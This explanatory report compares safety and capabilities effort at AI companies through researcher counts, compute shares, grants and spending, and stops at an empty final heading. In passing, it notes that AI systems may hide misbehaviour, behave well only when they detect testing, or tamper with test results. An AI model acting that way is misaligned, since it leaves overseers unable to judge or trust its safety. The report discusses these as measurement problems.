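# Measuring safety and capabilities effort in AI development by people, money, compute and automated agents

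## What input measures count and why people use them

AI companies put people, money and computing power (compute) into research. An input measure is a count of one of these resources, such as the number of researchers on a team or the percentage of a company's chips that a project uses. People compare these counts to judge whether work on making AI systems safe is keeping up with work on making them more powerful. The comparison now includes AI agents because companies have begun using them to do research. These agents are programs that use a trained model to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

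Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply, for example by finding better training methods or data. Safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, for example by testing models for deception or building tools to monitor agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI R&D" to cover both, along with security research. Other writers use the term only for capabilities work. For example, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) lists "AI R&D" and "safety R&D" as separate uses of compute. The broader sense suits a safety share, meaning safety research as a fraction of a stated total, because the total then includes safety research.

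### Why people count inputs

Researchers can roughly measure progress in capabilities by using the benchmark scores companies publish for new models, or by estimating how much less compute a model needs this year to reach last year's score. There is no agreed unit for safety. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI system may try to hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a lower failure rate may mean that a model is safer or only that it behaves well during tests.

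Staff, money and chips are easier to count. Personnel departments know how many people work in each role, accountants already separate R&D spending for tax purposes, and companies plan large training runs months ahead on reserved hardware. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues rate headcount, the distribution of compute and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute as moderately to highly feasible to report. They also rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it could show rivals how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them.

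Outsiders therefore depend on estimates or on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released figures on its own compute in September 2026. It argued in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing AI development. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the compute of several leading companies because, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, growth in research compute is a crucial ingredient in improving AI capabilities.

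Measuring inputs is also useful to anyone who wants to change the balance between safety and capabilities, because a board or a regulator can control inputs more directly than results. It can order a company to move chips from one use to another, but it cannot order a discovery. Lifland proposes regular, audited reports of compute use because enforcing almost any limit on the inputs to AI research, short of switching the chips off, would require them.

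### From inputs to lower risk

Governments needed to measure research long before AI was an issue. In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met with national experts at Frascati in Italy to agree on a common method for surveying research. The resulting manual became the international standard for R&D statistics, and its seventh edition is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). Statisticians who follow it count how much an organisation or a country spends on R&D and how many people carry it out. To qualify as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Chan and colleagues similarly restrict their count of researchers at AI companies, leaving out staff who build products on top of existing models, along with business, marketing and legal staff.

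The OECD would also like to measure the results of research, but says this is difficult because they may take a long time to appear, may benefit people far from those who did the work, and depend on other things being in place. The experts settled for measuring resources because they could compare them across countries and over time. Governments soon began to set R&D targets based on these comparisons, although the OECD says that advising on whether such targets are appropriate is beyond the manual's scope.

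The same difficulty arises in tracing a safety project from its budget to its effect. The input might be a month's use of a thousand chips. The activity is the experiments researchers run on them and the code they write. If the experiments go well, the output is something usable, perhaps a monitor that catches an agent tampering with test results. The outcome people care about is lower risk, which requires that companies install the monitor and that it still works on the next generation of models.

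Each step between inputs and progress is only loosely linked to the next. Chips can stand idle, and good experiments can find nothing. A more efficient algorithm can let a team do the same work with less compute. Activity can also grow much faster than output. Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Economists have formulas relating inputs to progress, and the debate over them is largely about how strong that relationship is.

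### Units for people and compute

The simplest measure of people is a headcount on a given date, but this counts someone who spends one day a week on safety the same as someone who works on it full-time. Statisticians therefore prefer the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which the OECD defines as the hours a person actually spends on R&D in a period, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research is 0.3 FTE. Someone who works 40% of full-time hours, spends 60% of that time on research and is active for only half the year is 0.12 FTE. Nobody can count for more than one FTE in a year, however many hours they work. The OECD also advises statisticians to check whether people below 0.1 FTE contribute enough to include.

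Agents do not fit this scheme because they can run day and night, and a company can start a thousand copies in the morning and stop them in the evening. The compute agents use is a steadier measure than their number.

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip on which most AI models run, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a week use 168,000 GPU-hours. Because newer chips do more work per hour, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest converting all compute into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Analysts also have to distinguish the compute a company uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

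R&D compute is the compute used for experiments, training and internal research, excluding what is used to serve customers. Inference, which means running a model that has already been trained, counts as R&D compute when a coding agent works inside the company but not when a chatbot answers a customer's question. An inference budget is the amount of compute, tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) or money that a company allows for running trained models, here as research workers. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024) includes such a budget in its definition of how much AI speeds up a company's researchers, allowing the company to spend up to as much on inference for AI assistance as it pays in salaries.

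Classifying work that serves both safety and capabilities is a bigger problem than choosing a unit. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so the counting rule determines how it is classified. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss useful capabilities work. They note that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities.

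These writers want to slow capabilities research, and a strict rule suits that purpose because a company under a limit would be tempted to relabel its projects. But the same rule gives too low a figure for safety effort. The remaining work isn't all safety work, because Westover and Sheffield also exempt some narrow product development.

### An invented company

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and 150 of them work on safety. It spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute and gives 6% of it to safety. Anthropic reported about the same share for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spends $1 billion of its R&D compute budget on running agents, and 12% of this agent compute goes to safety. This inference budget equals the payroll, as in Greenblatt's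 definition.

| What one counts | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Spending on researchers and R&D compute | $750 million | $11 billion | 6.8% |
| R&D compute | $600 million | $10 billion | 6% |
| Agents' compute | $120 million | $1 billion | 12% |

All four percentages are correct, so people can choose the one that suits them: a press office might cite the 15% and a critic the 6%. The share by spending is close to the share by compute because it is a weighted average and compute takes ten of every eleven dollars (1/11 of 15% plus 10/11 of 6% is 6.8%). As compute takes up more of the budget, the number of safety researchers has less effect on the spending figure. Outsiders may not be able to calculate that figure. Epoch AI splits AI companies' spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and the rest, but could not separate out Anthropic's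 staff costs.

The gap between 15% and 6% has at least two possible explanations. Each safety researcher in the invented company has $4 million of compute a year, while each of the other 850 has about $11 million. The safety team may be short of compute, or its work may need less. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually takes far less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not directly represent the overall effort on safety. We can't tell from the counts alone which explanation is right; we would also need to know what experiments the safety team would run if it had more compute.

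Counting rules can change the figures as much as the choice of input does. If each of the 150 safety researchers spends only half the week on safety, they count as 75 full-time equivalents, and safety's share of staff drops from 15% to 7.5%. If $1 billion of the compute listed as capabilities is mixed-purpose, a generous rule that counts all of it as safety raises safety's share of compute from 6% to 16%.

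### Amounts, shares, ratios and growth rates

The company's $600 million of safety compute is an absolute amount, and 6% is a share. The ratio of safety compute to capabilities compute is 6 to 94, or roughly 1 to 16. People often confuse shares with ratios, which matters more when the numbers are larger. For example, one safety researcher for every three capabilities researchers is a share of 25%, not 33%. A growth rate compares amounts at two dates but doesn't show how large they are. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives both an absolute amount and a growth rate for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and whose spending is growing fourfold each year.

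Suppose the invented company's R&D compute grows at that rate, from $10 billion to $40 billion, while its safety compute doubles from $600 million to $1.2 billion. The safety share falls from 6% to 3%, so it is true both that the company has doubled its safety compute and that it has halved safety's share. If nobody has joined or left, the share by headcount is still 15%. A share falls whenever safety grows more slowly than the total, so this company would have to quadruple its safety compute to stay at 6%. A share can also rise while safety compute falls. If R&D compute instead shrank from $10 billion to $5 billion and safety compute from $600 million to $400 million, the share would rise to 8% even though the safety team had lost a third of its compute.

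The choice between the amount of safety effort, its share of the total and its ratio to capabilities effort depends on how one thinks safety research works. If the field has a fairly fixed list of problems, each needing a certain number of experiments, the amount is useful because it determines how fast researchers can get through the list. But safety effort may grow and still fall behind if every advance in capabilities creates new safety problems, and then the share or the ratio is the better guide.

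Two companies can also have nearly the same safety share when only one of them has cut capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from customers. Suppose the invented company doubles its safety compute to $1.2 billion in one year. If the extra $600 million comes from compute for customers, R&D compute rises to $10.6 billion and the safety share to 11.3%, while capabilities research keeps its full $9.4 billion. If it comes from capabilities research, the safety share rises to 12% and capabilities research falls to $8.8 billion.

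### From one company to the whole industry

So far, safety has been measured as a share of the invented company's own R&D. If the company spends another $10 billion on compute for customers, safety takes 3% of all its compute. Leading developers are only part of the industry, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* indicates. If this company accounts for a tenth of the world's AI compute, the world total is $200 billion, and the company's $600 million of safety compute is 0.3% of that. The share of people also falls when the total covers the whole industry. If the industry employs 20,000 AI researchers, the company's 150 safety researchers are 0.75% of them.

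The drop from 6% to 0.3% comes entirely from the larger denominator. An industry-wide safety share would also need to include everyone else's safety work in the numerator. If the other users of AI compute devote 1% of their $180 billion to safety, the industry's total is $2.4 billion, or 1.2%. That share can change even if no company changes its priorities. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If the invented company also grew faster than the industry and came to use a fifth of the world's AI compute, the industry's safety share would rise from 1.2% to 1.4%, even if the company still devoted 3% of its compute to safety and everyone else still devoted 1%.

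## Counts of researchers

Nobody keeps a register of everyone who works on AI safety, so many writers rely on Stephen McAleese, who has twice estimated the size of the field from public information. In 2022 he counted about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives the 2025 total as 1,100. It also cites a much looser estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks.

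### Building a count from public information

For his 2022 count of AI safety researchers, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This definition excluded work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted scientists, engineers and analysts as researchers.

To list organisations for the 2025 count, he then searched with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that browses the web and compiles what it finds, and visited the organisations' websites himself. He found 70 technical organisations, from one-person projects to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which he estimated at 50 FTEs.

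McAleese read each organisation's team page, looked at LinkedIn and checked who had produced its research. Converting names into full-time equivalents takes judgement, because a team page rarely shows how much of someone's time goes to safety. He has described his final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. In 2022 he gave low, middle and high figures for each one, and these could be very far apart. His first figures for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge were 5, 10 and 70.

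A list of organisations misses people who work alone. In 2022, McAleese looked for them on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish. His first attempt counted several well-known authors twice because they were already listed under their employers. He then checked by hand everyone who had posted in the previous six months and added about 80 independents, academics and trainees, more than a quarter of his total of 300. The 2025 dataset has no such group, although it includes a few individuals by name. The apparent doubling from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025 therefore compares a broader group with a narrower one.

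Other counts of technical researchers in 2022 were between 100 and 200. 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500.

### Corrections from people in the field

Readers who knew the organisations soon found mistakes. One objected in 2022 that McAleese had counted ten people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that does not focus on AI safety, and fifteen at two organisations with no full-time research staff in this area. This reader estimated that there were about 55 non-technical researchers, not 93. McAleese deleted the two organisations and cut his middle figure for the Leverhulme Centre from 10 to 4, but he also added people elsewhere, and his published total for non-technical work is still about 100. He raised his figures for technical researchers at OpenAI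 and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each.

The 2025 dataset listed Apart Research, a safety research organisation, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which McAleese agreed was a mistake. Two versions of the dataset are online, one with 620 active technical FTEs and the other with 604, so corrections of this size hardly affect the total. Other errors were in opposite directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre, which the dataset now lists with 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce its count to about six.

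For the leading companies, whose figures matter more, McAleese estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another asked why the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that he had looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He had judged their size partly from their publications.

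He acknowledged that this could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time. If 400 people at one company each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 40 FTEs, as many as McAleese estimated for all of Anthropic.

### What the growth rates measure

McAleese also fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, though he also estimated growth there at roughly 30% a year.

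The 21% growth rate is less informative than it looks, because McAleese did not know how many people each organisation had employed in earlier years and assumed that it had always had its present staff. His data therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Under this assumption the field grows only when someone founds a new organisation, and the early totals are too high. A reader who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work, compared with about 50 in the model. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its current size, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year.

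An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, but part of it comes from counting more organisations. None of these rates is precise enough to show whether safety is falling behind. One reader compared the 21% with a guess that capabilities research grows by 30% to 40% a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. But OpenAI's total includes the staff who sell and run its products, and the 21% excludes all hiring by existing safety organisations.

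The revisions give some indication of how many people are still missing from the count. McAleese's 2022 model put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while his 2025 model put it above 100. Another reader inferred that he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, and guessed that the true figure for 2025 was also 50% to 100% higher than his count of 600, or 900 to 1,200. That guess is probably too high, because McAleese's new growth rule explains some of the revision, but 600 still looks more like a lower bound than a best estimate.

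### Safety staff at four companies

For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. She called her figures a rough estimate. The totals here come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of her column.

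According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose how she counted safety staff or define a safety role. The label could cover alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy, and trust and safety, which deals with users' abuse of a product. Mentat also cites about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, though these figures may come from other reporting. If they are right and consistent with Olson's total, Anthropic and DeepMind have about 170 between them.

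Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 85 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs at the same four companies, with none at xAI. Olson's total of 373 is three and a half times as large. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the definition, since the figure for OpenAI rises from 25 people to about 200. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical count for the whole field from about 600 to about 900. That would be too high if her total includes many people in policy or in trust and safety.

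Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) extends her comparison to the whole industry, but McAleese's 1,100 people would need at least two large airliners. The same article contrasts OpenAI's staff of about 4,500 with the seven members of its Mission Alignment team, which the company disbanded in February 2026. Those seven were not OpenAI's entire safety staff. They moved to other jobs in the company, so the number of people working on safety fell only if some of those jobs are outside safety.

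Even the number of employees is uncertain. Intelligibberish gives Anthropic about 1,500 employees in March 2026, but a month earlier Olson (2026) had reported roughly 2,000, in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*. A hundred safety researchers would be 6.7% of 1,500 employees or 5% of 2,000.

Total staff is also a poor denominator because it includes people who do no research. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it has 200 safety staff and that number stays the same, their share of the workforce falls from 4.4% to 2.5%, even if every new employee works in sales.

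The companies could settle much of this themselves by reporting headcount, which Chan and colleagues consider fairly easy to do. But the three kinds of measurement that Anthropic proposed for the public to follow don't include a count of staff. They cover how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

### Job openings as a check

Companies that don't publish staff numbers still advertise vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, sorted the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, having grown in a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

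They did not report safety as a separate category, but in their figures research is a small part of OpenAI's hiring. The company's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Safety roles would be some fraction of those 50, unless OpenAI files them under another heading.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Openings can therefore be a poor guide to an organisation's size. *Coverage roster*, a June 2026 snapshot of safety organisations' hiring systems, lists 24 openings at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and three at METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In McAleese's 2025 count, the two were about the same size, with 29 and 31 FTEs respectively.

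A count of safety openings also depends on who labels the jobs. In August 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but it grouped safety with policy and security. Many of these roles may be in security, since nearly half of the AI companies' jobs on the board required information-security skills, according to an analysis available that spring. Protecting a company's model weights from theft reduces a real risk, but it isn't technical safety research in the narrow sense.

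Job openings are more useful for following one company over time. According to *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily and maintains a database that includes staff numbers. Researchers could use the archive to track safety's share of new openings, if they classify jobs the same way each time.

### Trainees

By late April 2026, nobody had published a reliable count of the people working on AI safety that year, but more was known about those trying to enter the field. Organisers of research fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors, expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Governance fellowships would train several hundred more.

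The method of counting these fellows could change the total a great deal. If each did three months of full-time research, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, about as many as McAleese's whole technical count. A headcount on a single day would include only those in a programme at the time, and a list of permanent staff would omit nearly all of them.

Counting every fellow as a new member of the field would also overstate how many people join it. MATS, an unusually prestigious programme, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. The proportion is probably lower for short or remote programmes, and people who attend two programmes are counted twice. Jobs are also limited, and safety organisations look for people who can already work independently because they lack senior researchers to supervise beginners.

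### Which way the errors run

McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers is probably too low, because it leaves out academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, company employees who spend part of their week on it, and many groups in China. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI who raised some of these points suggested calling the figure the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured.

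Other errors make the counts too high. Safety organisations employ managers, event organisers and accountants, and someone counting from a team page can easily include them as researchers. Broad job titles inflate counts at the companies, and may have inflated Olson's total. Including policy staff nearly doubles the count for the safety field, from 600 to 1,100. That is reasonable for a count of everyone who works on AI risk, but not for a comparison with capabilities researchers, because the capabilities count excludes the companies' lobbyists and lawyers.

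Based on this evidence, between 600 and 1,000 FTEs were probably doing technical safety research in late 2025 or early 2026, with the upper half of that range more likely. The number of people who contribute something is larger, perhaps several thousand. Neither figure accounts for differences in how much researchers achieve.

### The claim of 100,000 capabilities researchers

The best-known comparison is about 300 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. It comes from *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published on his website, For Our Posterity, in 2023. He compared 100,000 capabilities researchers with the 300 safety researchers from McAleese's first count, which he described as "counting generously".

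The estimate of 100,000 researchers had much less evidence to support it. Aschenbrenner noted that 30,000 people had attended ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and on that basis thought it plausible that at least 100,000 researchers worked on machine learning or AI in total. He did not explain how he got from one number to the other. Attendance is also a weak basis because ICML was held online that year, so people could join without travelling.

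In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that more than 100,000 people worked on capabilities and about 100 on technical safety, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. McAleese mentioned Todd's figure in his first count but thought the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

The meaning of the 100,000 figure also changed as people repeated it. In the body of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner described them as all researchers working on machine learning or AI, but in the next sentence and in the summary he called them capabilities researchers. Someone who uses standard methods to read medical scans belongs in the first group but hardly in the second. A commenter on the essay's forum copy then wrote of 100,000 or so researchers, developers and entrepreneurs driving humanity towards disaster.

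Aschenbrenner also gave rough figures for individual companies. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than humans. DeepMind had 10 to 20 alignment staff out of more than 1,000 employees. Anthropic had 20 to 30 people on alignment and interpretability out of somewhat more than 100. The ratio of other staff to alignment staff was about 56 to 1 at OpenAI and roughly 4 to 1 at Anthropic.

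His figures for the three companies come to between 2.5% and 3.8% of about 1,500 employees. Olson's 3.4% for 2026 falls inside that range, but the figures aren't directly comparable. He counted a few research teams, while she included xAI and seems to have counted a wider range of safety roles. If she did, the share of staff doing alignment research may have fallen.

### One ratio with three denominators

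The ratio varies greatly with the group used as the total. The widest group is all machine-learning researchers in the world, and the figure of 100,000 is still only a guess. A narrower group is the technical staff of the four companies in Olson's count. Nobody has published that number, so the table below uses 5,500, assuming that half of their 11,000 employees are technical. The narrowest group is the people who work directly on frontier models, the most advanced ones. The table uses 1,100 for this group, a tenth of all employees, which is consistent with the share of job openings at OpenAI and Anthropic that are in research (7% to 12%). Openings are an uncertain guide to existing staff, so the last two rows are illustrations rather than estimates.

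Each total is paired with a low and a high count of safety staff. For the world, the low count is McAleese's 600 and the high count is 3,000, an assumed value for the "several thousand" from 80,000 Hours. For the companies, the low count is McAleese's 85 and the high count is Olson's 373. Each ratio is the number of other people in the group divided by the number of safety staff.

| Group | Assumed total | Ratio with low safety count | Ratio with high safety count |
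|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning researchers | 100,000 | 166 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Technical staff at four companies | 5,500 | 64 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| People working on frontier models | 1,100 | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The highest ratio in the table is about eighty times the lowest. Changing the safety count alters the ratio by a factor of about five or six, while changing the total from the top row to the bottom row alters it by a factor of about fourteen. Better counts of safety researchers would therefore help less than agreement on whom to compare them with.

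The 2 to 1 ratio is the least believable. It assumes that all 373 of Olson's safety staff work directly on frontier models, although some may work in policy or trust and safety. It also defines safety broadly and everything else narrowly. The most alarming ratios come from the opposite mistake, comparing a short list of dedicated safety researchers with everyone who has ever trained a neural network. A count that excludes academics who occasionally do safety work should also exclude academics who occasionally improve a training method.

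Which group to count depends on the question. The world total shows how many people have skills they might bring to safety, which was part of Aschenbrenner's point, since he hoped to recruit them. It is a poor measure of the balance of effort on the most powerful systems, because most of the 100,000 have no part in building them. A better count for that purpose covers the technical staff of the leading companies and the outside researchers who study the same models.

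A company could make its ratio much more reliable by publishing full-time-equivalent counts of safety and capabilities staff every year under a fixed definition, with mixed-purpose work listed separately. Relabelling would then no longer change the counts, though a fall in either one might also mean that AI agents had taken over some of the work.

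## Tallies of spending and grants

Money for AI safety comes from donors, governments and the AI companies' own budgets. Donors publish much of what they give and governments announce their programmes, but the companies, which probably spend the most, disclose almost nothing. Stephen McAleese, who counted the researchers, also collected spending estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025. They include about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million for spending in 2019 by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.

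### Donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest donor in McAleese's tally for 2023, giving about $46 million to AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security, and recruiting and training new people. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

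A few large grants account for much of the increase. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Epoch AI produces many of the best estimates of company spending, and it gets money from Coefficient, the largest safety donor.

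Outsiders who add up Coefficient's grants get different totals from its own. An estimate posted with *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the 2024 total for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) at $63.6 million, well under half of the figure Coefficient now reports. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, puts the total at $400 million, based on 226 public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which probably leaves out some work that those funds cover.

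The bulletin is still the most useful overview of the other donors. These are its five largest:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

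Including smaller donors, the totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less certain. The figure for Macroscopic comes from a job advertisement. The compiler's figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, is twice the increase in a running total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the five. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The bulletin assumes that a quarter of this will go to AI safety. But the relevant programme, AI resilience, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so safety research in the narrow sense could receive far less than $250 million.

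### Government institutes

The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. That taskforce grew into the UK AI Security Institute, which in 2025 put its funding at £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that started with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Counting the whole fund as government money would therefore wrongly include company contributions.

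The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has received much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, separately promised $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of this, so adding the foundation's programme to Open Philanthropy's grants counts that $5 million twice.

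These budgets are also hard to classify. Both institutes replaced "safety" in their names during 2025. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) treats this as part of a wider retreat by governments from international work on AI safety. The British institute studies criminal misuse and cyberattacks as well as the control of AI systems, so only part of its £66 million funds what an alignment researcher would call safety research.

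The institutes also compete for staff with the organisations that donors finance. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that the institutes have had a hard time keeping people (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new organisation Resolution, was previously the British institute's chief scientist. Resolution's $160 million grant is nearly twice the institute's annual budget, although it may have to last several years.

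### Inside the companies

McAleese estimated what companies spent on safety in 2023 by asking what their safety teams would cost as independent nonprofits. For each company, he multiplied the size of the team by a typical salary and then by two, to cover benefits, offices, compute and other expenses. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. He estimated a total of $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a small company called Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

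He thought this was probably too low because companies use more compute than nonprofits. Epoch AI's breakdown of company costs suggests that the omission is large. It took the Anthropic figures from press reports of the company's projections for 2025. It used published accounts for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026.

| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
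|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Other compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

All three companies spend more on R&D compute than on their entire staff. Doubling salaries to estimate spending may work for a nonprofit that rents a few chips, but it leaves out most of the resources a researcher at an AI company uses. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but Anthropic's later accounts show revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, close to the projected $4.5 billion.

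Those accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public. The cover page mentions a "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", but the filing does not appear to give a figure for safety spending, and accounting rules don't require one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure for the first half of the year as a single expense, which covers training, research and customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes ten main points about the filing, the first of which is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, but none of them mentions a safety budget.

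Without such a figure, outsiders could not use the accounts to check any spending rule, including the proposal that AI companies devote a third of their R&D budgets to safety. They can make a rough estimate for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. R&D made up about 60% of its compute costs in 2025, though that share may have fallen since then because Anthropic has many more customers. If R&D took between a third and 60% of the quarter's spending, and safety got 6% of that, as it did in the one week Anthropic reported, then safety compute cost $200 million to $360 million that quarter, or $800 million to $1.4 billion a year, excluding salaries.

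By this estimate, Anthropic alone spends about as much on safety as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. One week is weak evidence of a year's spending, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety. But even if the true figure is a quarter as large, a tally that covers donors and governments but not companies omits one of the largest sources of safety money.

### From 10,000 to 1 down to 12 to 1

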